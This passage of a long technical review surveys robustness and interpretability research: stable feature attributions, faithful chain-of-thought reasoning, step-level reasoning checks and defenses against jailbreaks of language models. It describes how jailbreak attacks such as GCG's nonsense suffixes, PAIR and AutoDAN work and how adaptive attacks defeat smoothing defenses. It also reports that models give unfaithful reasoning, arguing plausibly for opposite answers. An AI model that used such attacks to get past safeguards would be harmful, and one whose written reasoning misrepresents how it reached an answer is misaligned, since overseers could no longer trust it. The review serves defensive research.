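| ViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth 19-pixel strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

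Some of the gain comes from ViT-B's size, but a transformer comparable to ResNet-50 still reached 31.6% certified accuracy. The drop in ordinary accuracy is small by the standards of certified defenses. ViT-B with wide strips scores three points below an ordinary ResNet-50, though almost nine below an ordinary ViT-B.

### Stable explanations

At Penn, Wong used smoothing to certify explanations themselves. A feature attribution scores each part of an input, and a common way to use it is to keep the top-scoring quarter and hide the rest. Revealing more of the input can change the model's answer, even when the selected parts alone produce the original answer and so seem enough to explain it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which the model still answered "goldfish" with only the selected parts visible,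 but revealing one more patch changed the answer to "axolotl".

Xue and his co-authors call an explanation stable if revealing more features never changes the predicted class. Let α be a mask that selects some features of x, and let x ⊙ α be the input with everything else hidden. The explanation is stable if f(x ⊙ α′) and f(x ⊙ α) give the same class for every mask α′ that includes all the features in α. For an image of 64 patches with 16 selected, there are 2⁴⁸ such masks, or about 280 trillion. They therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, that the class stays the same when up to r features are added to the selected ones. A second guarantee is that it stays the same when up to r unselected features are hidden from the full image.

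Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ, and averages the class probabilities over the copies. Any one feature appears in only a fraction λ of the copies, so revealing it can move each average by at most λ. In the worst case the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ. If their averages on the masked image are p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe up to

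r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

With λ = 1/8 and a lead of 0.75, one can add any three features. Xue and colleagues coordinate the masks so that there are only 64 different ones, then average over all of them. Independent random masks would make an exact average impossible to compute. Ordinary smoothing would not work either, because adding noise to a mask partly reveals features that the mask should hide.

The guarantee is weak in practice and applies only to the smoothed model. At λ = 1/8, that model receives an eighth of the image at a time, and even a perfect lead of 1 covers only four added patches. Accuracy falls as λ gets smaller, especially for ResNet-50. Attacks suggest that the real radius is often much larger than the proven one, sometimes as much as half the image.

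### From every addition to most additions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate is the share of all ways to add up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. One estimates it by trying random additions. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

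N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

samples. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 738, however large the model or the image. The method needs no smoothing, so the guarantee applies to the original model at its full accuracy. It also gives useful results for large additions, such as 100 of an image's 196 patches, where multiplicative smoothing can prove nothing.

This approach gives up a worst-case guarantee. The paper includes a certificate for "hard" stability, meaning that no addition changes the prediction. At the same settings, the certificate requires that all 59 randomly sampled additions leave the prediction unchanged, but this only shows that exceptions are probably rarer than 5%. If an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, there are 529,544 ways to add up to three more, and more than 26,000 of them could still change the prediction. The certificate would therefore not protect against someone choosing the patches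 on purpose. For a doctor who wants to know whether an explanation is a fluke, the average is arguably the better measure.

LIME and SHAP, a related tool based on game theory, gave more stable explanations than gradient-based methods on images, but the methods hardly differed on tweets. Jin and colleagues also found that light smoothing, which hides at most half the features on average, usually made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy.

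A stable explanation can still be useless or wrong about the world. An explanation that selects the whole image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. If a model mistakes every chain-link fence for a ballplayer, an explanation that selects the fence may be stable even when there is no player in the picture. In medicine, an explanation can be just as stable when the diagnosis is wrong, and the selected patches may mean nothing to a radiologist.

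### Scoring groups of features

Scoring features one by one can fail even for very simple models. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Revealing either one alone changes nothing, so each should score 0. Revealing both changes the output by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. No pair of scores meets all three conditions, and the errors across them always total at least 1.

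*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proved a lower bound of this kind for larger polynomials. The bound grew roughly exponentially when the team computed it for increasing numbers of features. The proof uses the dual of a linear program, as Wong and Kolter's image certificates do. Scoring groups of features removes the problem, since the pair above can have a single score of 1. The team also proved that one group per term is enough to represent any polynomial without error, but training still has to find suitable groups.

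A Sum-of-Parts model wraps an existing network in three steps:

1. A trained module selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the input's features.
2. The existing network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone.
3. A second trained module gives the groups weights, many of them zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

The weights show exactly how the groups' predictions combine, but how the network gets from a group to its prediction is as obscure as before. To check that the groups' shapes did not give away the answer, Weiqiu You and colleagues gave a second network only the shapes, and it did no better than chance.

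The method is much less accurate than the original network. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the error rose from 9.7% to 26.7%. This was still the best available result for this type of explanation, as the lowest error among 14 competing methods was 30.6%. But few people would accept nearly three times as many errors in exchange for an explanation. On a reading comprehension test, the error rose less, from 31.8% to 36.6%.

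The team tried Sum-of-Parts on a problem in cosmology. Cosmologists cannot directly measure Ωₘ, which describes how much matter the universe contains, or σ₈, which describes how unevenly that matter is spread, so they train networks to infer both from simulated maps of matter. The groups that Sum-of-Parts selected matched two structures cosmologists already recognize, voids (large regions with little matter) and clusters (small dense spots).

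| Structure | Average contribution to predicting Ωₘ | Average contribution to predicting σ₈ |
|---|---|---|
| Voids | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters | 34.0% | 28.5% |

The importance of voids agrees with earlier work by Matilla and colleagues. The greater weight of both structures for Ωₘ is a new finding, according to You and colleagues. These figures describe what one model uses on simulated maps, and its squared error was almost three times that of the original network. The figures give cosmologists a good reason to look more closely at voids, but they are weak evidence about the universe itself.

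### Agreement with experts

Voids and clusters are useful because cosmologists already think in those terms. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how well groups of features match experts' concepts across six datasets. For example, surgeons had outlined organs in 1,015 images of gallbladder surgery. The score of a proposed group of pixels is its overlap with the best-matching outline, divided by the total area they cover. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does, and the FIXScore is the average over all pixels. Where no outlines exist, experts helped define a scoring formula. On the matter maps, a group scores well if it is all void or all cluster.

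| Dataset | Best grouping method | Random groups | Whole input as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.364 | 0.108 | 0.465 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.342 | 0.043 | 0.215 |
| Matter maps | 0.559 | 0.551 | 0.548 |
| Supernova measurements | 0.262 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Politeness in four languages | 0.685 | 0.648 | 0.607 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 0.118 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Scores are not comparable between datasets. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods agree poorly with experts, and the table supports them, but it also shows a problem with the score. On the surgery dataset, treating the whole picture as one group scores higher than every real method, though such a grouping is completely uninformative. This happens because the formula for a single group reduces to the share of the picture taken up by the largest outlined region, which is big in this dataset. On the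 matter maps, random groups score nearly as well as the best method. The X-ray outlines came from a trained model instead of radiologists, so calling them "expert" is questionable.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model uses the groups. It can show that a surgeon would recognize the terms in an explanation, but the explanation could still be false.

### Reasoning that a program carries out

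Language models can produce their own explanations by writing out steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. The steps are easy to read, but they may not be how the model reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes leading models that gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

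Researchers still disagree about how to test for this. A common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the written steps mention it. Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out the hint may make the account incomplete without making it false, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

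In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) made sure that the written steps produce the answer by having the language model translate the question into a program, which an ordinary solver then runs. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) lists the languages used as Python, Datalog (for logical queries) and PDDL (for planning). For example, to find how many eggs are left when someone buys three boxes of twelve and breaks five, the model writes 3 × 12 − 5, and Python returns 31. If the model misreads the question and writes 3 × 12 + 5, Python returns 41, and anyone can see the mistake in the program.

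The method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues report these relative gains in accuracy:

| Type of problem | Relative gain |
|---|---|
| Math word problems | 6.3% |
| Planning | 3.4% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 5.5% |
| Inferring relations | 21.4% |

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* set records on seven of the datasets with GPT-4 and Codex, two OpenAI models of the time. Those models are now very old, so the gains don't show how much a solver would add today. The argument for faithfulness doesn't depend on the model's age, but it covers only the second half of the process, when the solver runs. Nobody can see why the model chose a particular translation, such as why it wrote a plus sign. The University of Pennsylvania's page for the paper lists making the translation interpretable as an open challenge. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes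 a similar system that guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

### Checking each step of an argument

Many arguments don't translate into a program. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), You, Xue and colleagues check whether each written step in such an argument follows from what came before. This is difficult because errors spread. In their example, a model copies x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic slip to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows from the one before, so a language model judging the whole chain may approve it.

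Their method, ARES, judges each step using only the earlier claims it has kept. It starts from the facts given in the question. A second model, called the entailment model, estimates the probability that the claims kept so far imply the next step, and ARES keeps the step with that probability. It repeats this process N times, and a step's score is its average probability over the runs. Steps that depend on an earlier bad step score low because most runs have already discarded the bad step.

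If the chain has m steps, N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / 2ε² runs put every score within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten steps and ε = δ = 0.1, that means 265 runs and up to 2,650 calls to the entailment model, which is a lot for checking one answer. The "true value" is the score that infinitely many runs with the same entailment model would give, so if that model is bad at logic, more runs won't correct its errors. ARES also assumes the starting facts are true, and a chain can pass every check even if the model that wrote it reached its answer another way.

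Wong and colleagues compared ARES with other ways of finding bad steps, using F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. ARES averaged 72.1% across four benchmarks, 8.2 points above the best alternative. On very long synthetic chains it scored 90.3%, a lead of 27.6 points.

Results on more realistic chains were much closer. The table shows F1 scores on two of the benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the judge.

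| Benchmark and judging model | ARES | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 49.8% | 57.9% |

On PRMBench, the best alternative to ARES was to show the model the whole chain and ask which steps were wrong. ARES has a clear advantage when chains are long and early errors affect every later step. For shorter chains, or with a weak entailment model, the simpler check is at least as good and needs far less computation.

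## Defending language models against jailbreaks

Jailbreaks do to language models roughly what adversarial examples do to image classifiers, but it is harder to prove anything about them. For images, Wong could define a set of perturbations and prove something about all of them. Language models have no comparable set because an attacker can type anything. His first defense for language models borrows smoothing from image classifiers, and its guarantee depends on an assumption about how fragile the attack is.

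### How SmoothLLM works

In July 2023 Kolter and three co-authors published GCG, an automated attack whose prompts end in a string of nonsense characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings break easily. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna, an open model, from 98% to below 1%. An ordinary request usually still makes sense with a few typos, and the defense exploits this difference:

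1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically about ten.
2. In each copy, change a fixed share q of the characters at random. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defense does not know where a nonsense string is, or whether there is one.
3. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge (a separate program) mark each answer as safe or jailbroken.
4. Take the majority verdict and return one of the answers that agree with it.

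If most of the answers contain the forbidden content, the user gets one of those answers. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial models. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the paper in 2025.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Robey and colleagues call a nonsense string "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies do, which has probability

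P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With α = 0.8 and five copies, the probabilities of three, four and five successes are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the defense holds about 94% of the time. An α of 0.8 is plausible. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the nonsense string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If eight changes to the string are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.8.

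| Copies | Defense succeeds if α = 0.8 | Defense succeeds if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% |

Voting amplifies whichever side is ahead. If a typical copy fails to stop the attack, adding copies makes things worse.

The SmoothLLM certificate is much weaker than the ones for images, which cover every attack in the perturbation set. It covers only k-unstable attacks, and a defender can't know k for a prompt that hasn't arrived.

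The assumption isn't strictly true even for GCG. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured how often GCG still worked on Llama 2 after a given number of character changes. Success fell gradually, to about 11% after three changes, 4% after six and 2% after ten on their fitted curve, which never drops below 1.3%. So they let the attack succeed with probability up to ε even after k changes, which lowers the bound on α to (1 − ε) times the chance that k changed characters land in the string. They also use the correct binomial coefficient to calculate that chance, where the 2024 revision of *SmoothLLM* uses a wrong one. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten copies are enough for a 95% guarantee.

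I would be wary of that figure unless ε is required to hold for each string separately.

The measured rate is an average over many strings. If one string in twenty still worked after every change and the rest always failed, the average would still be 5%, but voting would not stop that string.

### Results and costs

In 2023, Wong and colleagues published PAIR, an automated red-teaming method that uses prompts in ordinary language to find weak points in a model. According to Wong, Meta used PAIR in developing Llama 3, and Anthropic used it to test Claude models. The table shows attack success rates for PAIR and GCG with and without SmoothLLM, which made ten copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy.

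| Model | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

SmoothLLM and a simple perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks statistically odd, both stopped nearly all GCG attacks, with average attack success rates of 0.75% and 0.5% respectively. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, which succeeded 21% of the time on average, compared with 36% against the filter. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to target a stand-in for SmoothLLM, but the adapted attack did no better than the original.

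Using ten copies requires running the model ten times for every message, including harmless ones. Fewer copies can be enough. With two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to 13.9%, partly because a tie counts as safe.

The loss of answer quality is more serious. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical common sense, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in one continuous patch. Changing the same share of characters at scattered positions lowered it to 66.1%. On OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, scattered changes lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 33.8% to 24.8%, no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on that test as particularly close, which understates the drop.

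They also propose a fix, which is to count a prompt as an attack only if every altered copy produces a jailbreak, and otherwise to answer the original prompt. They report that this restores full quality on an instruction-following test and still stops the attacks. As written, though, the rule would undo the defense, because when the altered copies defeat an attack, the model would then answer the original prompt, which still contains the working attack. The experiments probably used a different rule from the one in the text.

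### Rewriting the prompt instead

Changing characters works best against attacks that depend on exact characters. If an attack relies on the meaning of a prompt, a few typos leave it intact, just as they would an honest question, which is probably why PAIR still succeeds on Vicuna almost half the time. The certificate also doesn't apply to such attacks, because they contain no separate string that could be k-unstable.

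Wong and Robey helped address this problem in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the copying and voting but has a language model rewrite each copy. The model can correct spelling, change the verb tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat. A small trained network selects the rewrites for each prompt. It tends to select summaries for attacks, because a summary can remove misleading framing, and light edits such as spelling correction for harmless requests.

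The next table gives results on Vicuna. AutoDAN is another automated attack that uses readable text. The last column is the share of requirements met on an instruction-following test.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

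Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains, stops more attacks than semantic smoothing but makes the model much less useful. Semantic smoothing's main achievement is keeping nearly all of the model's usefulness. The comparison favors it somewhat, because the team trained the network that picks rewrites on other examples from the GCG and PAIR attacks and the same instruction test. The training data did not include the AutoDAN attack, and semantic smoothing still defended against it much better than SmoothLLM did.

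These tests reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model. When Ji and colleagues ran the attacks directly against a model defended by semantic smoothing, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 48% and 56% against SmoothLLM. Semantic smoothing also has no certificate, because nobody has a formula for the chance that a paraphrase defeats an attack.

### How the defenses have aged

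In 2026 both methods serve mostly as baselines for newer defenses, and they perform poorly. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran the clearest test in *Breaking the Assumptions*, trying 100 ordinary-language jailbreak prompts, collected mostly from public sources, on six open models.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
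| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

Neither defense helped on average, even though nobody had tailored the prompts to get past them. The small increases could easily be chance, and with 100 prompts per model, even Phi-4's 14-point jump is weak evidence of harm. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense. Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defense, so adding SmoothLLM to one of them could only make it less safe, at least against these prompts.

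Attackers who adapt to the defense succeed more often. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, a 2026 paper that proposes a newer smoothing defense, reports success rates from 8% to 60% against SmoothLLM when the attack targets the defended model. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested semantic smoothing on models that take both images and text. At least one of the paper's attacks succeeded for 81% of the forbidden requests, and doubling the number of copies did not help. Semantic smoothing was still the stronger of the two outside defenses in that comparison.

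Some newer work does not use smoothing. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compare their defense with moderation classifiers (models trained to recognize harmful prompts or answers) and a filter made of several cooperating language models.

### JailbreakBench

Success rates like these are hard to compare across papers. The table lists four results for the same attack (PAIR) on the same model (Vicuna), from three papers that Wong co-authored.

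| Test | No defense | SmoothLLM | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SmoothLLM* | 82% | 47% | 35 |
| *JailbreakBench* | 69% | 55% | 14 |
| Semantic smoothing paper, reused prompts | 100% | 46% | 54 |
| Semantic smoothing paper, attack on the defended model | 76% | 48% | 28 |

Depending on the test, SmoothLLM either halves PAIR's success rate or barely reduces it. The papers differ in which requests they use, how they run the attack, how many characters they change, and who decides whether an answer counts as a jailbreak.

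Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench* because the field had no agreed definition of a successful jailbreak, and researchers calculated costs in incompatible ways and often kept their prompts or code private. The benchmark has 100 forbidden requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are new and the rest come from earlier collections. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, so that researchers can check whether a defense simply refuses everything on that topic. For example, one forbidden request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

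To choose an automated judge, the team had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six judges on all 300.

| Judge | Agreement with labels | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
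| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The keyword rule counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, and it is barely more accurate than random guessing. *SmoothLLM* used it for its headline GCG results. This probably did not make the defense look better than it was, since the rule mainly overcounts jailbreaks, and GCG's success rate also fell sharply under better judges. The benchmark uses Llama 3 70B as its judge, which is about as accurate as GPT-4 and has public weights, so its behavior will not change without notice.

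The shared rules fix the models, system prompts, answer length and sampling settings. Contributors submit the actual prompts so that others can rerun them, and they may not use the official judge while developing a method. The organizers flag any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This check matters because Llama 2 refused over 60% of them with no defense, so its excellent resistance to attacks may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

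SmoothLLM performed worse on the benchmark than in earlier tests. Robey and colleagues had reported that RandomSearch, another automated attack, almost never succeeded against it, but Chao and colleagues recorded success rates of 68% on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4. One reason may be that the earlier figure came from the best of many settings, whereas the benchmark used only one. Even the higher figures are lower bounds, because the benchmark reused prompts found on undefended models.

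The benchmark has only 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. Its original target models are long out of date, but the requests are still in use. Google tested Gemini 1.5 on them, and *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) uses them to evaluate its defense.

### Why models break rules

SmoothLLM treats the model as a black box and does not explain why jailbreaks work. *Logicbreaks*, which the University of Pennsylvania lists as a 2025 conference paper by Xue, Avishree Khare, Alur, Goel and Wong, gives a formal explanation. It models rule-following as logical inference with rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". Suppose the rules are "if A, then B" and "if B and C, then D", and the known facts are A and C. The first step adds B, the second adds D, and then nothing new follows. Correct inference keeps every known fact, applies every rule whose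 conditions hold, and adds nothing else. A safety policy can take the same form, such as "if a request is for malware, then refuse".

The team proved that a transformer with a single layer can carry out this kind of inference, but that a suitably written prompt can still make it go wrong. A model that can follow a rule may therefore not follow it reliably when someone is trying to interfere. They also found that jailbreaks of real language models produce patterns of attention (the weight a model gives each earlier part of the text) that fit the theory. The match is suggestive, but a proof about one layer doesn't establish why jailbreaks work on a model with dozens of layers.

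Language models may fail to follow rules that get too little attention, so Guardieiro, Stein, Khare and Wong tried increasing that attention in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method, InstABoost, multiplies the attention on the instruction by a constant and rescales all the attention weights so that they again add up to 1. If an instruction receives 10% of the attention and the constant is 5, its share rises to 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. In the paper's tests, InstABoost controlled models' behavior better than either the instruction alone or latent steering, a family of methods that directly adjust a model's internal activations.

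InstABoost needs access to the model's internals, so only someone running the model can use it. It strengthens whatever instruction that person chooses, good or bad, so it is best seen as a tool for control that works as a defense when the boosted instruction is a safety rule.

### Looking for failures nobody has listed

A fixed benchmark can only find the failures its designers thought of. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), by Brown, Prithvi Balehannina, Jin, Havaldar, Hassani and Wong, describes the method behind the evaluator agents in the cyberbullying project. The agents write new tasks that target the model's suspected weaknesses. The team found hundreds of tasks on which leading models of the time failed systematically, in areas from forecasting to online harassment. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated the connection between quantum computing and human-level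 AI. This kind of profiling is good at finding problems, but it can't show that a model has no others.

Another 2025 paper by the group, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, measures how well safeguards work against people who hide their goals.

AI agents make evaluation even harder because they can do harm before giving a final answer. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on agents built from two small models and found that an agent's final answer can be safe even when its planning, memory or tool use is not. SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench assess only the final answer, while Stein's searches of agents' logs for safety violations and cheating examine the intermediate steps.
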